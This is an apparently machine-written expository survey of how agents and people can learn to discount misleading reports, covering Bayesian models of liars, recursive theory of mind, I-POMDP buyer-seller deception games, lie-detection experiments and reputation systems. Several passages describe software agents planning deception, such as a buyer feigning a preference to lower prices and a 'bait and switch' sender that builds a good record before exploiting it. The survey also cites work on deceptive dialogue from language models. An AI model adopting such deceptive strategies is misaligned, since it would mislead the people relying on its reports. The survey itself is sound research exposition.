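# Whether agents can learn to discount misleading reports

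## How a misleading report corrupts a belief

People learn much of what they know about the world from other people. A friend recommends a doctor, a newspaper rates a candidate, or a queue outside a bakery suggests that the bread is good. Software agents that trade or negotiate with one another learn the same way. Learning from others saves effort, but it also gives anyone who would profit from a learner's mistake a chance to mislead them.

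The usual protection against misleading reports is to discount them, which means giving them less weight than they would deserve from a sender known to be honest and competent. Researchers in several fields have long asked how much to discount and whether agents can learn the right amount from experience. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) finds versions of this problem in formal epistemology, cognitive science, economics and applied work on online safety.

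The sender is the agent that produces a report, and the listener is the agent that changes its beliefs after receiving it. A report may be a sentence or any action from which an onlooker draws a conclusion, such as a shopper walking past one stall to reach another. The sender and listener may each be a person, a robot or a computer program.

### Lies, misleading actions and honest errors

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief in another agent in order to gain by it, though definitions differ. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) requires the intention and the false belief but not the gain. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) requires an ulterior goal. *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) does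 not require a wish to harm the victim, and it counts deliberate inaction that maintains a false belief as deception. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) avoids mentioning beliefs and intentions because it is contentious whether artificial agents have them. Including gain in the definition is useful because a listener that can guess what the sender stands to gain has a clue about which of the sender's reports to doubt.

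A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that the hearer will believe it. The statement can still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about the hiding place.

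Deception does not require a lie. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. An honest error is different, because someone who sincerely announces that the enemy has terrible weapons may be wrong but is not lying.

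An honest mistake and a deliberate lie can leave the listener with the same false belief, but they suggest different things about the sender's next report. An honest sender errs when it misperceives or misjudges something, whatever the truth is, while a deceiver's false reports tend to encourage whatever it wants the listener to do. A listener can use this difference only if its method of updating beliefs can account for it.

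### Bayes' rule and the trusting listener

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, A or B, and the listener has no idea which. Its prior, the probability it gives to the prize being in A before hearing anything, is therefore 0.5. A sender takes a quick look inside the boxes and says "A". An honest sender names the right box 90% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(A, given "A") = P("A", given A) × P(A) ÷ [P("A", given A) × P(A) + P("A", given B) × P(B)]

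The likelihoods, P("A", given A) and P("A", given B), are the probabilities of hearing the report "A" if the prize is in box A and if it is in box B. For an honest sender they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the listener's belief that the prize is in box A becomes 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. The belief changes according to the ratio between the likelihoods, here nine to one, so a report that is equally likely in both cases leaves it unchanged.

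Researchers often deliberately build listeners that, like this one, assume honesty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) formalises a "naïve" listener, which assigns probability 1 − ε, for some small ε, to whatever a speaker tells it about a feature of the world. In the box example, ε is 0.1.

Suppose the sender is a fixed liar, one that says "A" whatever is in the boxes, perhaps because it earns a commission each time somebody opens box A. The trusting listener still raises its belief to 0.90, although the report carries no information and the belief should stay at 0.50. If the sender repeats itself and the listener treats each repetition as independent evidence, three reports raise the belief to 0.999. The listener calculates correctly but starts from the wrong likelihoods, and Bayes' rule can't correct likelihoods that the listener takes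 for granted.

### Allowing for a liar

A more careful listener gives even odds to an honest sender and a fixed liar, and averages their probabilities of saying "A". If the prize is in A, it will hear "A" with probability 0.95, halfway between the honest sender's 0.9 and the liar's 1. If the prize is in B, it will hear "A" with probability 0.55, halfway between 0.1 and 1. After it hears "A", Bayes' rule puts the probability that the prize is in A at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.55), or 0.63, which is higher than the 0.5 it started with but lower than the 0.9 it would reach if it were sure the sender was honest.

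Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, generalise this averaging. Their listener replaces the official likelihood σ with τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where τ is its degree of trust and ρ is what it expects to hear if the official account is wrong. In the box example, τ is 0.5 and ρ describes the fixed liar. They reach the formula by keeping all the properties that characterise ordinary Bayesian updating except one, that only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. The agent is still Bayesian, but it is unsure where its information comes from.

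Without that property, a half-trusting listener discounts a report more when an honest sender would rarely make it. Suppose an honest sender seldom speaks, so that its chances of saying "A" fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.09 and 0.01. The ratio is still nine to one, so a fully trusting listener's belief in A still rises to 0.90. The half-trusting listener's belief now rises only to 0.52, because a report that an honest sender would hardly ever make is much more likely to have come from the liar. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that it raises the suspicion of a scam.

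The careful listener has to work out both where the prize is and what kind of sender it is dealing with, so it must keep track of every combination of prize location and sender type.

| Prize | Sender | Before the report | Chance of hearing "A" | After hearing "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | honest | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Box A | fixed liar | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Box B | honest | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
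| Box B | fixed liar | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The rows for box A add up to 0.63, as found earlier. The rows for the liar add up to 0.67, so hearing "A" raises the listener's probability that the sender is a liar from 0.50 to 0.67 before anyone opens a box. This happens because a fixed liar always says "A", while an honest sender says it only half the time.

Then the listener opens box A and finds it empty, so the prize was in B. Only the two rows for box B remain, and they give odds of ten to one that the sender is a liar. The probability that it is a liar therefore rises to 0.91. Had the prize been in A, the probability would have been 0.53, slightly above the initial 0.5. A correct report about A does little for the sender's reputation if a liar would have made the same report.

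On a fresh question, with a new prize and a new pair of boxes, the same sender's "A" now raises the listener's belief in box A only from 0.50 to 0.52. But a fixed liar never says "B", so a "B" must come from an honest sender, and the listener gives it full weight, moving to 0.90 for box B. A listener that trusted this sender less, whatever it said, would make too little use of that report. Schulz and colleagues make the same point about newspapers. A left-leaning paper's endorsement of a progressive candidate gives a reader little information, while a Republican paper's endorsement of a Democrat should count for more.

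### When to ignore a report and when to reverse it

An inverting liar calls for a different response. It looks into the boxes as carefully as an honest sender would and then names the opposite of what it found, perhaps because it wants the prize for itself, so it is wrong 90% of the time. *Would a robot trust you?* describes an experiment in which developmental psychologists used this sort of sender with small children. An adult advises on which of two boxes holds a sticker. "Helpers" point to the right box, and "trickers" always point to the wrong one.

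A listener that knows it is facing the inverting liar should reverse the report, so on hearing "A" it should assign a probability of 0.10 to box A and 0.90 to box B. If it knows it is facing the fixed liar, it should ignore the report, because "A" is equally likely wherever the prize is. The fixed liar does not need to know where the prize is, so its report carries no information about the location. The inverting liar has to know the location to avoid naming it, so a listener that has recognised the habit can recover that information. Schulz and colleagues draw the distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated lying, which requires some grasp of the facts, from "bullshit", which does not.

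In practice the listener seldom knows which kind of sender it has. If the sender is an inverting liar with probability q and otherwise honest, a listener who hears "A" should give box A a probability of 0.9 − 0.8q. At q = 0.25 that is 0.70, down from 0.90 for a sender known to be honest. At q = 0.5 it is 0.50, so the report carries no information, even though either kind of sender would be highly informative if the listener could identify it. When q is above 0.5, hearing "A" should make the listener think box A is less likely. If q starts at 0.5 and the listener discovers that one report was false, q rises to 0.90, and after the next "A" the probability of box A should be only 0.18.

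A merely biased sender can warrant any of these responses, depending on how strongly its report favors one side. In Schulz and colleagues' task, imaginary news stations report on whether a blue or a green policy is better, and each report gives the verdicts of five experts. At the biased station, each expert endorses blue 90% of the time when blue is better and 50% of the time when green is better. If all five endorse blue, the probability that blue is better is 0.95, and if four do, it is 0.68. If only three do, it falls to 0.19, so a narrow majority for blue from this station is evidence for green.

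The liars also differ in how easily the listener can detect them. A fixed liar always gives the same report, such as "A". If the listener knows that the prize is equally often in A and B, it can detect this liar without anyone opening a box, because the liar is 32 times as likely as an honest sender to say "A" on five separate questions. An inverting liar says "A" and "B" equally often, as an honest sender does, so the listener can't tell the two apart without some independent evidence of where the prize is. Learning to discount either liar therefore requires some feedback or outside knowledge.

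Feedback alone is not enough either, because what a listener learns from it depends on which kinds of liar the listener had considered. Suppose two listeners hear "A", find the prize in B, and then hear "B" on the next question. The listener that had considered only one kind of liar, the fixed liar, goes to 0.90 for box B, as before. The other began with equal odds on an honest sender, a fixed liar and an inverting liar, and it goes to 0.18. Neither calculation shows which set of liars was the right one to start from.

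### Theory of mind and levels

The liars described so far follow fixed rules. A deceiver that pays attention to the listener will adapt its reports. For example, once the listener has learned to reverse what it hears, a liar that has been inverting its reports does best to start telling the truth. Planning this way requires theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends. Sarkadi and colleagues treat theory of mind as a precondition for deception, because a sender with no model of the listener's mind can cause a false belief only by accident.

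Theory of mind can be nested. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) gives the example of Amy, who knows that Ben knows that she knows about a surprise party. A level k agent models another's reasoning k steps deep.

An old joke, retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a speaker and a listener can each reason one level beyond the other. A traveller is going to Pinsk and doesn't want his companion to know. If he gives the companion no thought, he says "Pinsk", and a companion who assumes he is that simple believes him. If he foresees this, he says "Minsk", but a companion who expects the trick concludes that he is going to Pinsk. If he foresees that too, he truthfully says "Pinsk" and relies on being disbelieved. In the joke, the companion sees through this as well and calls him a liar for telling the truth.

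Research papers do not all number these steps the same way. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses the I-POMDP, a formal model in which an agent plans while holding beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and its levels start at −1. The thoughtless traveller is at level −1, the companion who believes him at 0, the traveller who says "Minsk" at 1, the companion who expects it at 2, and the double bluffer at 3. Each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level below it. Top and colleagues count how many times an agent switches from one mind's perspective to another's, starting from 0 for an agent that considers only visible behaviour and facts about the world. An agent that infers somebody's tastes from their choices is therefore at level 0 on the first scale but above 0 on the second.

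The careful listener in the box example can discount misleading reports without considering what the liar is thinking. It can treat "some senders always say A" as a fact about the world, much as it might know that some scales read too high. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough.

### Four views of how a listener should protect itself

One view is that the listener should model the deceiver, interpreting each report in light of what the sender wants and how it expects the listener to respond. Another is that the listener should judge the source by its record and its interests, keeping a running estimate of how often each sender is right without modelling the sender's private reasoning. A third view, from logic, is that the fault lies in belief revision rules that require an agent to accept whatever it hears, and that better rules would let it reject a report or accept only part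 of it. The fourth is that no listener can model every deceiver, so it should notice when a sender's behaviour no longer fits the listener's model and then act defensively, as Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) propose in *ℵ-IPOMDP*.

Views differ partly on what a listener can be expected to know, including whether it can list in advance the kinds of liar it may meet and how often it learns the truth afterwards. They also differ on whether a patient deceiver can build up a good record on small matters and exploit it on a large one, and on how much caution harms the listener. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates overly cautious agents that come to believe a guileless partner is tricking them, and do worse as a result. Such false suspicion, in which a listener treats an honest or merely random sender as a deceiver, raises the question of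 whether deeper reasoning protects a listener or only gives it more to be wrong about. Another question is whether a listener that believes a lie and discovers it later can still take back everything it concluded from it.

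## The case for modelling the deceiver's reasoning

In the box example, the listener's conclusion depended on which kinds of liar it had considered. Researchers who want the listener to model the deceiver reply that this list need not be arbitrary, because liars have motives. The fixed liar might want a commission and the inverting liar might want the prize itself, while a sender that shares the listener's winnings would name the right box. A listener that knows what the sender stands to gain can therefore work out how much to discount the sender's reports before hearing any.

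On the strongest version of this view, a listener can discount reports correctly only by modelling the sender's reasoning. A self-interested sender lies when lying benefits it and otherwise tells the truth, so the same words from the same sender can deserve full weight on one occasion and none on another. To tell these occasions apart, the listener has to work out whether the sender would benefit from lying.

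### Computing the likelihood of a report

The I-POMDP turns this idea into a calculation. It extends the POMDP, a model of a single agent that cannot see the true state of the world and so plans with probabilities over the possible states. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, explains that each possibility an I-POMDP agent considers pairs a state of the world with a model of what the other agent believes, wants and can do, and how well it can observe.

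The careful listener's table in the box example was a small version of this, except that the careful listener assumed the chances of hearing "A" and an I-POMDP listener computes them. For each row it takes the sender's position and works out the expected payoff, U, of every report the sender could make, given how the sender expects its audience to react. It then turns the payoffs into probabilities:

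P(report) = exp(λ × U(report)) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × U) over all possible reports

The number λ describes how reliably the sender picks the report with the highest utility for itself. At λ = 0 the sender chooses at random, and as λ grows the sender comes closer to always choosing that report. The listener uses the resulting probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

Suppose λ is 3, and the sender knows where the prize is and expects the listener to open whichever box it names. If the sender earns one unit whenever the listener opens box A, it says "A" with probability 0.95 wherever the prize is, and the listener should ignore the report. If it earns one unit when the listener finds the prize, it says "A" with probability 0.95 when the prize is in A and 0.05 when it is in B, and the listener should believe the report. Only the sender's interests differ between the two cases.

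The full update also tracks the sender's beliefs, which change as the sender makes observations and hears messages. The listener cannot see those observations, so it considers each observation the sender might have made, weights it by its probability and simulates how the sender would have revised its beliefs.

The simulated sender needs a model of the listener to predict how the listener will react, and that model may contain another model of the sender. An I-POMDP stops this regress at a chosen depth. A level k listener simulates only senders below level k, and the agent at the lowest level does not model other agents. Gmytrasiewicz lets a listener consider several lower levels at once, while Alon and colleagues (2023) allow only the level immediately below.

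### The buyer and the seller

The 2023 study applies these calculations to a buyer and a seller with opposed interests, who deal with each other once, in three stages. In the first stage, the buyer starts in a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. It walks to one fruit and eats it, gaining the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but not how much the buyer values either fruit. In the second stage, the seller sets a price for each fruit. In the third, the buyer has to buy one of them, gaining its value minus its price, and the seller earns the price.

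The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. So in the first stage, a buyer that thinks no further ahead does better with the apple whenever it values the apple at more than the number of steps needed to reach it. Its walk is therefore a report about its tastes, even though it sends no message.

The level −1 buyer follows this rule, with a little randomness. The level 0 seller assumes it is watching such a buyer and starts by treating every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely. If the buyer walks eight steps for the apple, the seller concludes that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer, which is a sound inference for a level −1 buyer, and sets a price just below 8.

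Before moving, the level 1 buyer works out what the seller will infer from its move. Suppose the apple is one step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5. The table shows roughly what each first move earns under the study's rules, ignoring the randomness in the agents' choices.

| First choice | Gain in the maze | Seller's price for the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
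|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | about 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | about 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The buyer loses one point by eating the unwanted apple but saves about four. When the apple is within about two steps, the level 1 buyer takes it whatever its tastes. It also adjusts its choices slightly at longer distances. When the apple is seven steps away, the buyer must value it at about 7.5 or more to choose it more than half the time. The level 0 seller expects this threshold to be 7, so it underestimates how much some buyers like the apple and offers it to them at too low a price.

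Alon and colleagues' buyer maximises only what it gets from the fruit, whereas some earlier researchers rewarded their agents for concealment. Alon and colleagues stress that deception arises from theory of mind combined with interests that conflict with the other agent's, not from theory of mind alone.

The level 2 seller performs the same Bayesian update as the level 0 seller but takes its likelihoods from the level 1 buyer. If the apple is one step away, a level 1 buyer takes it whichever fruit it prefers, so the choice carries no information about its preference. The seller therefore keeps its prior belief and prices the two fruits alike. As the apple gets farther away, feigning a preference for it takes more steps, and the seller raises the apple's price, though more slowly than the distance grows. Once the apple is farther away than the orange, choosing it is strong evidence of a real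 preference, because a buyer hiding its preference would have taken the orange.

A single score for this buyer's reliability could not reproduce that pattern, since it would give too much weight to short walks and too little to long ones. A seller could learn the pattern without any theory of mind by keeping a separate record for each distance, but that would require many dealings with similar buyers, and here the seller has only one.

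Scepticism keeps the seller from forming a false belief, but it cannot recover information that the buyer has withheld. In the example above, the level 2 seller still offers the orange for about 5 to a buyer that would have paid 9.

The level 3 buyer anticipates this wary seller. If the buyer walked the nine steps to the orange, the seller would take that as strong evidence that it wanted the orange and would charge a high price for it. So the level 3 buyer behaves much like the level 1 buyer and tries only small ruses, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like theirs.

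Alon and colleagues write in their abstract that suspicious sellers "learn to reinterpret or discard" the buyer's signals, but what the level 2 seller learns, within a single deal, is the buyer's tastes. It already knows that buyers bluff, because the researchers built the level 1 buyer's decision procedure into it. The study therefore shows how sceptical a seller should be once it has the right model of the buyer, but not how a trusting seller might acquire that model by being cheated. The researchers mention one suggestive case from animal behaviour. Some birds of the crow family use elaborate ruses to hide their food when another bird is watching, but only if they have stolen food before.

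### Measuring deception and scepticism

Alon and colleagues use information theory to measure the interaction between the buyer and the seller, with one quantity for each side and a third for the gap between them.

The measure for the sender is mutual information, I(r; a), where r is the buyer's preferences and a is its first choice. It measures how much, on average, an observer who knows how the buyer chooses would learn about its preferences from seeing that choice. The level −1 buyer's choices are the most informative, particularly when the two fruits are about equally far away. The level 1 buyer reveals much less, especially when one fruit is close. The level 3 buyer reveals slightly less than the level 1 buyer at some distances but cannot reduce the overall figure much further.

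For the listener, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They compare the seller's belief after seeing the choice with its belief before:

D(after ‖ before) = the sum, over all possibilities, of P(after) × log₂[P(after) ÷ P(before)]

The change in a listener's belief is measured in bits, and a smaller change means a more sceptical listener. In the box example, hearing "A" moves the trusting listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of 0.53 bits. The wary listener, which allows for a liar, moves only to 0.63, a change of 0.05 bits. The level 0 seller changes its belief after every choice it sees, while the level 2 seller does so less, and not at all when the chosen fruit was very close.

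This measure records how far a belief moves, regardless of direction or accuracy. A listener that recognises an inverting liar and moves from 0.50 to 0.10 also scores 0.53 bits, although it has concluded the opposite of what it heard. A listener scores zero whether it ignores an honest sender or a fixed liar, so a low score is good only when the sender deserves little weight.

The third quantity does depend on the sender. It is the divergence between the sender's actual habits and the habits the listener attributes to it, so it measures how badly the listener has misread the sender. If the sender in the box example is a fixed liar, the trusting listener's assumptions are off by an average of 1.74 bits per report and the wary listener's by 0.47. In the fruit game, this divergence is large when a level 0 seller meets a level 1 buyer, and much smaller when a level 2 seller meets a level 3 buyer.

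### Messages that may be insincere

The buyer's report was an action with a visible downside, but speaking has almost no downside, so a listener has less evidence for judging a spoken report. Gmytrasiewicz imagines a guest leaving a hotel in Palo Alto who expects it to be about 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside. The guest's friend Joe says it is 45. Joe may have set his weather app to Chicago, or he may be a prankster who would enjoy seeing the guest walk out in a heavy coat.

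The communicative I-POMDP, which adds messages to the I-POMDP, keeps these two explanations apart. It treats a message as an action by the sender and as an observation by the listener. In simplified form, the listener weighs each combination of a state of the world and a state of the sender's mind by multiplying four terms:

P(message, given what the sender believes and wants) × P(the sender's belief, given what it observed) × P(what it observed, given the world) × the prior

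The first term measures sincerity, and the next two measure how well informed the sender is. Joe's misconfigured app would affect what he observes, while his taste for pranks would affect what he says about it. A listener that doesn't distinguish between the two can still discount Joe's reports, but it cannot predict that he will be reliable on subjects where a false answer wouldn't amuse him.

Gmytrasiewicz computes the sincerity term with the same formula as for any other action, so a sender is sincere to the extent that sincerity benefits him, now or in the future. If Joe expects the guest to stop believing him, or to play a trick in return, the prank may not be worth it, and the guest has some reason to trust him. If the two will never meet again, the guest lacks that reason and should check the temperature before relying on Joe's report.

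A two-player version of the "tiger game", a standard test problem for POMDPs, shows how the update works when sincerity is not in doubt. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Each player can listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 60% of the time. The players gain 20 each if both open the door with the gold, lose 50 each if both open the tiger's door, and lose 100 each if they open different doors.

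A player that has heard two growls from the left puts the probability that the tiger is there at 0.69. If its partner then reports a 0.6 probability for the left, the player raises its estimate to 0.77, exactly as it would after a third growl. After further growls and messages that all point to the left, the player reaches 0.94 at the fifth step instead of the eighth. The partner's later messages partly repeat what the player told it earlier. Unlike the trusting listener in the box example, the player keeps track of why its partner believes what it does, so it avoids counting the same growl twice.

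If the player suspects that its partner has other interests, it adds models in which the partner would gain by misleading it. The report of 0.6 for the left might then come from a partner that heard a growl on the right and wants the player to open the right-hand door, so the player trusts the message less. The player also becomes more suspicious when its partner's messages disagree with the growls it hears itself. Gmytrasiewicz describes this case but does not work it through, and leaves what he calls a Bayesian lie detector to later research. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021) took up sincerity and deception within the same Bayesian approach in *Telling Friend from Foe*.

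The approach has a weak point at the bottom of the hierarchy, where a level 0 listener has no model of the sender and so can't reason about why the sender said something. Gmytrasiewicz proposes that this listener take messages literally and form a weighted average of the message and its previous belief, though he acknowledges that this is not a Bayesian update. The choice of weight affects the higher levels. A level 1 sender has a reason to lie only if it thinks the listener will believe the lie, and a level 2 listener's suspicion depends on how gullible it thinks that sender expects it to be.

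Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, replaced the fixed weight with one that the literal listener learns. Their simplest example has two states of the world and two messages. The listener starts by treating sender reliabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 as equally likely, and has a sensor that is right 85% of the time. When the sensor and the message agree, the probability that the sender is perfectly reliable rises from 0.33 to 0.57, and the probability that it always says the opposite of the truth falls from 0.33 to 0.10. In the full version, the listener counts how often each message arrives in each state. After 30 steps in the tiger game, its estimates came close to the sender's true habits, which the researchers had generated at random.

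This listener learns how much weight a report deserves by counting, without modelling the sender's motives. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that a higher-level sender might exploit it with a "bait and switch", building up a good record and then abandoning it. They did not test this, as their senders kept the same habits throughout each run, but the argument for modelling motives is mainly about senders that change their habits when they benefit from doing so.

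### How people design and detect lies

If discounting requires reasoning about the sender, people who are good at it should do some of that reasoning. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) tested this in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* with a two-player lying game. The sender sees a true number and reports a number to the receiver. Higher reports earn the sender more if the receiver accepts them. The receiver can accept a report or call it a lie, and loses out by accepting a lie or making a false accusation.

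The design fills a gap in earlier research, where people usually had little reason to think about what the other side would find believable. Most experiments on lie detection had asked people to judge faces, voices and pauses, which are weak evidence, and had found that their accuracy was close to chance. In most experiments on lying, the liars had faced no risk of being caught.

In Oey and colleagues' model, the receiver combines how often each true number occurs with how often a sender who saw it would make the report in question. Suppose a sender who sees a nine always reports it, and one who sees anything else claims a nine one time in 20. If real nines come up once in 100 rounds, a claimed nine is a lie 83% of the time. If they come up in a quarter of rounds, it is a lie only 13% of the time. The sender chooses the report with the highest expected payoff, given the chance that the receiver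 will challenge it.

Each side's choice depends on the other's, so in a contest each may keep revising its choice without ever settling on one. Oey and colleagues avoid this problem by having each player assume that opponents reason to different depths in fixed proportions. They note that researchers usually tune these proportions to fit human behaviour, without checking them against how deeply people's real opponents reason.

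This model was compared with three simpler explanations. In the first, everyone dislikes telling big lies and so adds a little to the truth. In the second, some people always tell the truth and the rest add a little to it. In the third, senders want to earn as much as possible but assume that the receiver challenges reports at random, so they should tell the largest lie available. None of these senders would adjust their lies to what the receiver is likely to find plausible.

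In the first experiment, senders told more or less extreme lies depending on which numbers were common and on what each player stood to gain, and receivers changed which reports they challenged in response to the same factors. But senders might have matched their lies to the common numbers simply because those numbers seemed plausible to them. The second experiment therefore gave senders an audience with false beliefs about which numbers were common. Senders knew these beliefs were false but still tailored their lies to them, which is hard to explain unless they were representing the receiver's point of view.

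This is good evidence about liars but weaker evidence about listeners. The second experiment, which best separates the explanations, tests only the senders, and the two explanations based on a dislike of big lies make no prediction about detection. *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022) goes further on listeners. It proposes that people can infer some of the truth from a lie, as a listener could if it knew how liars distort the truth.

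Teo, Wu and colleagues, in *Leave a trace*, a 2025 conference paper, tested both sides with actions instead of words. Two housemates have rooms in different parts of an apartment. One of them takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back, and a detective has to decide from the crumbs who took it. A naive suspect takes the shortest route, and a naive detective assumes that the suspect did so. A sophisticated suspect minimises a weighted sum of the route's length and the probability that a naive detective will accuse it, so it may make a detour to leave crumbs nearer the other person's room, and a sophisticated detective expects this.

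In the first experiment, 100 people drew routes to the fridge and back in nine apartments. The researchers told half of them to fetch a snack and the other half to steal a third housemate's snack without leaving obvious evidence. The thieves' return routes were about 2.2 floor tiles longer than the other group's (95% credible interval 1.4 to 3.0), but the two groups' routes to the fridge, when they could not yet drop crumbs, were about the same length. People thus planned their deception on the part of the trip the model predicted, but took shorter detours than the roughly 4.5 tiles it predicted.

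In the second experiment, another 100 people first drew six routes as suspects and then played detective. They saw 27 scenes with crumbs on the floor and marked on a slider which housemate had probably taken the snack. Those who knew that the suspect might be trying to mislead them were less certain. The model predicts this, since crumbs are poorer evidence when either suspect might have taken a roundabout route. But people might also move their sliders towards the middle out of general caution, without simulating anyone's route. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and conclude that people plan deceptive actions well but struggle to reason about other people's deceptive plans.

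Both studies therefore give stronger evidence of recursive reasoning in people who deceive than in people who have to discount the deception. Deceivers also have the easier task, because they need to predict what one observer will conclude from one action, while the observer has to consider every action that an honest person or a deceiver might have taken.

### The cost of recursion

The main practical objection to modelling the deceiver is the amount of computation it takes. If a listener considers M possible models of the other agent at each level, a level k listener has to solve about M^k planning problems. With ten models, that means 100 problems at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4. Each problem is also hard to solve. Planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows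 a fast general method for it. Gmytrasiewicz notes that planning without such a limit is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Alon and colleagues themselves say that computing the best policy accurately and in time is practically infeasible at higher levels.

Researchers have partly addressed the amount of computation required by using approximations. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replaced exact calculation over all possible beliefs with random samples. Schwartz, in *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted tree search, which concentrates computation on the more promising sequences of moves. Teo and colleagues sampled 1,000 routes for each suspect instead of listing them all. These methods reduce the computation at each level, but the number of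 nested problems still grows with depth.

However, a listener may not need to reason very deeply. In the fruit game, moving from level 0 to level 2 gave most of the protection, and the level 3 buyer could do little to overcome it. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels, and earlier theoretical work generally stopped at level 2. If most deceivers reason at shallow levels, a listener can reason more deeply than they do with a manageable amount of computation. Reasoning too deeply about a simple sender also carries risks beyond the extra computing time.

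Even with faster computation, the listener would still need to know which models to consider. The level 2 seller knows how its buyer plans and is uncertain only about the buyer's tastes, and the wary player in the tiger game needs some idea of what a false friend would gain. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon names two major difficulties with theory of mind: having the correct model of the other agent, and matching the depth of reasoning to the opponent and the situation. He thinks people are unlikely to build a computational model of everyone they meet, or to reason recursively without good reason.

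## The case for judging a source by its record and its interests

People rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, because thermometers have usually been right. The case for judging a source by its record is that a listener can treat other people in much the same way. In Bayes' rule, the sender's private reasoning matters only through the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of each report given each possible state of the world. A listener that estimates these by counting does not have to choose a model of the sender or match the sender's depth of reasoning, the two difficulties that Alon raised.

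Counting a source's errors also works for senders that nobody anticipated. If a source is wrong four times in ten, whatever the truth is, its next report deserves the same weight whether the source is careless or corrupt, as long as it keeps behaving the same way. Keeping a record can also make senders more honest, since a seller who expects to be rated has a reason to deliver the goods. When a source has little or no record, the listener can still consider what the source stands to gain. The listener doesn't need to simulate a salesman's thoughts to know that he earns a commission.

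### Counting true and false reports

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple rule for online marketplaces, where buyers can seldom take a distant seller to court. The listener begins by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r true reports and s false ones, its estimate is:

reliability = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

A source with no record therefore starts at 0.50, and one with seven true reports and one false report has a reliability of 0.80. The rule is named after the beta distribution, the curve that describes the listener's belief about the source's reliability. The curve is wide after eight reports and narrow after 800, even if the average is the same.

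Listeners can pool their experience by adding up their counts. This assumes that the ratings are independent, so a rumour that ten raters repeat would count ten times. Raters may also lie, so Jøsang and Ismail discount each rating according to the rater's own reputation. They split an opinion into belief, r ÷ (r + s + 2); disbelief, s ÷ (r + s + 2); and uncertainty, the remainder. They then multiply the rater's belief and disbelief by the listener's belief in the rater, and add whatever this removes to the uncertainty.

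Suppose a rater with three good marks and no bad ones gives a seller one good mark. The listener's belief in the rater is 3/5 and the rater's belief in the seller is 1/3, so the listener's discounted belief in the seller is their product, 0.20, and the uncertainty is 0.80. When these values are converted back into counts, the rater's good mark counts as half a mark. It would count as 0.29 of a mark if the rater had three good marks and three bad ones, and as nothing if the rater had no record.

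This scheme judges raters by how they behave as traders, but an honest trader may still lie about a competitor. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, instead judge advisers by their advice. Their system, TRAVOS, helps software agents choose partners in open networks. An agent first applies the beta rule to its own dealings with a possible partner. It asks others only if it has too little experience to be confident in the result.

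Suppose an adviser reports that a seller kept 17 agreements out of 18, which gives a reliability of 0.90. TRAVOS looks up the earlier occasions on which this adviser gave a similar opinion, say between 0.8 and 1, and checks how the agent's own dealings then turned out. If nine out of ten went well, there is a 0.68 probability that the true success rate after such praise is between 0.8 and 1. TRAVOS then moves the opinion towards complete ignorance, so that it is only 68% as far from ignorance as it was. The estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.77, and the 18 reported dealings count as about six. If only five of the ten had gone well, the probability would be 0.01 and the praise would count for almost nothing. This adjustment also stops an unreliable adviser from outweighing the others by claiming thousands of dealings.

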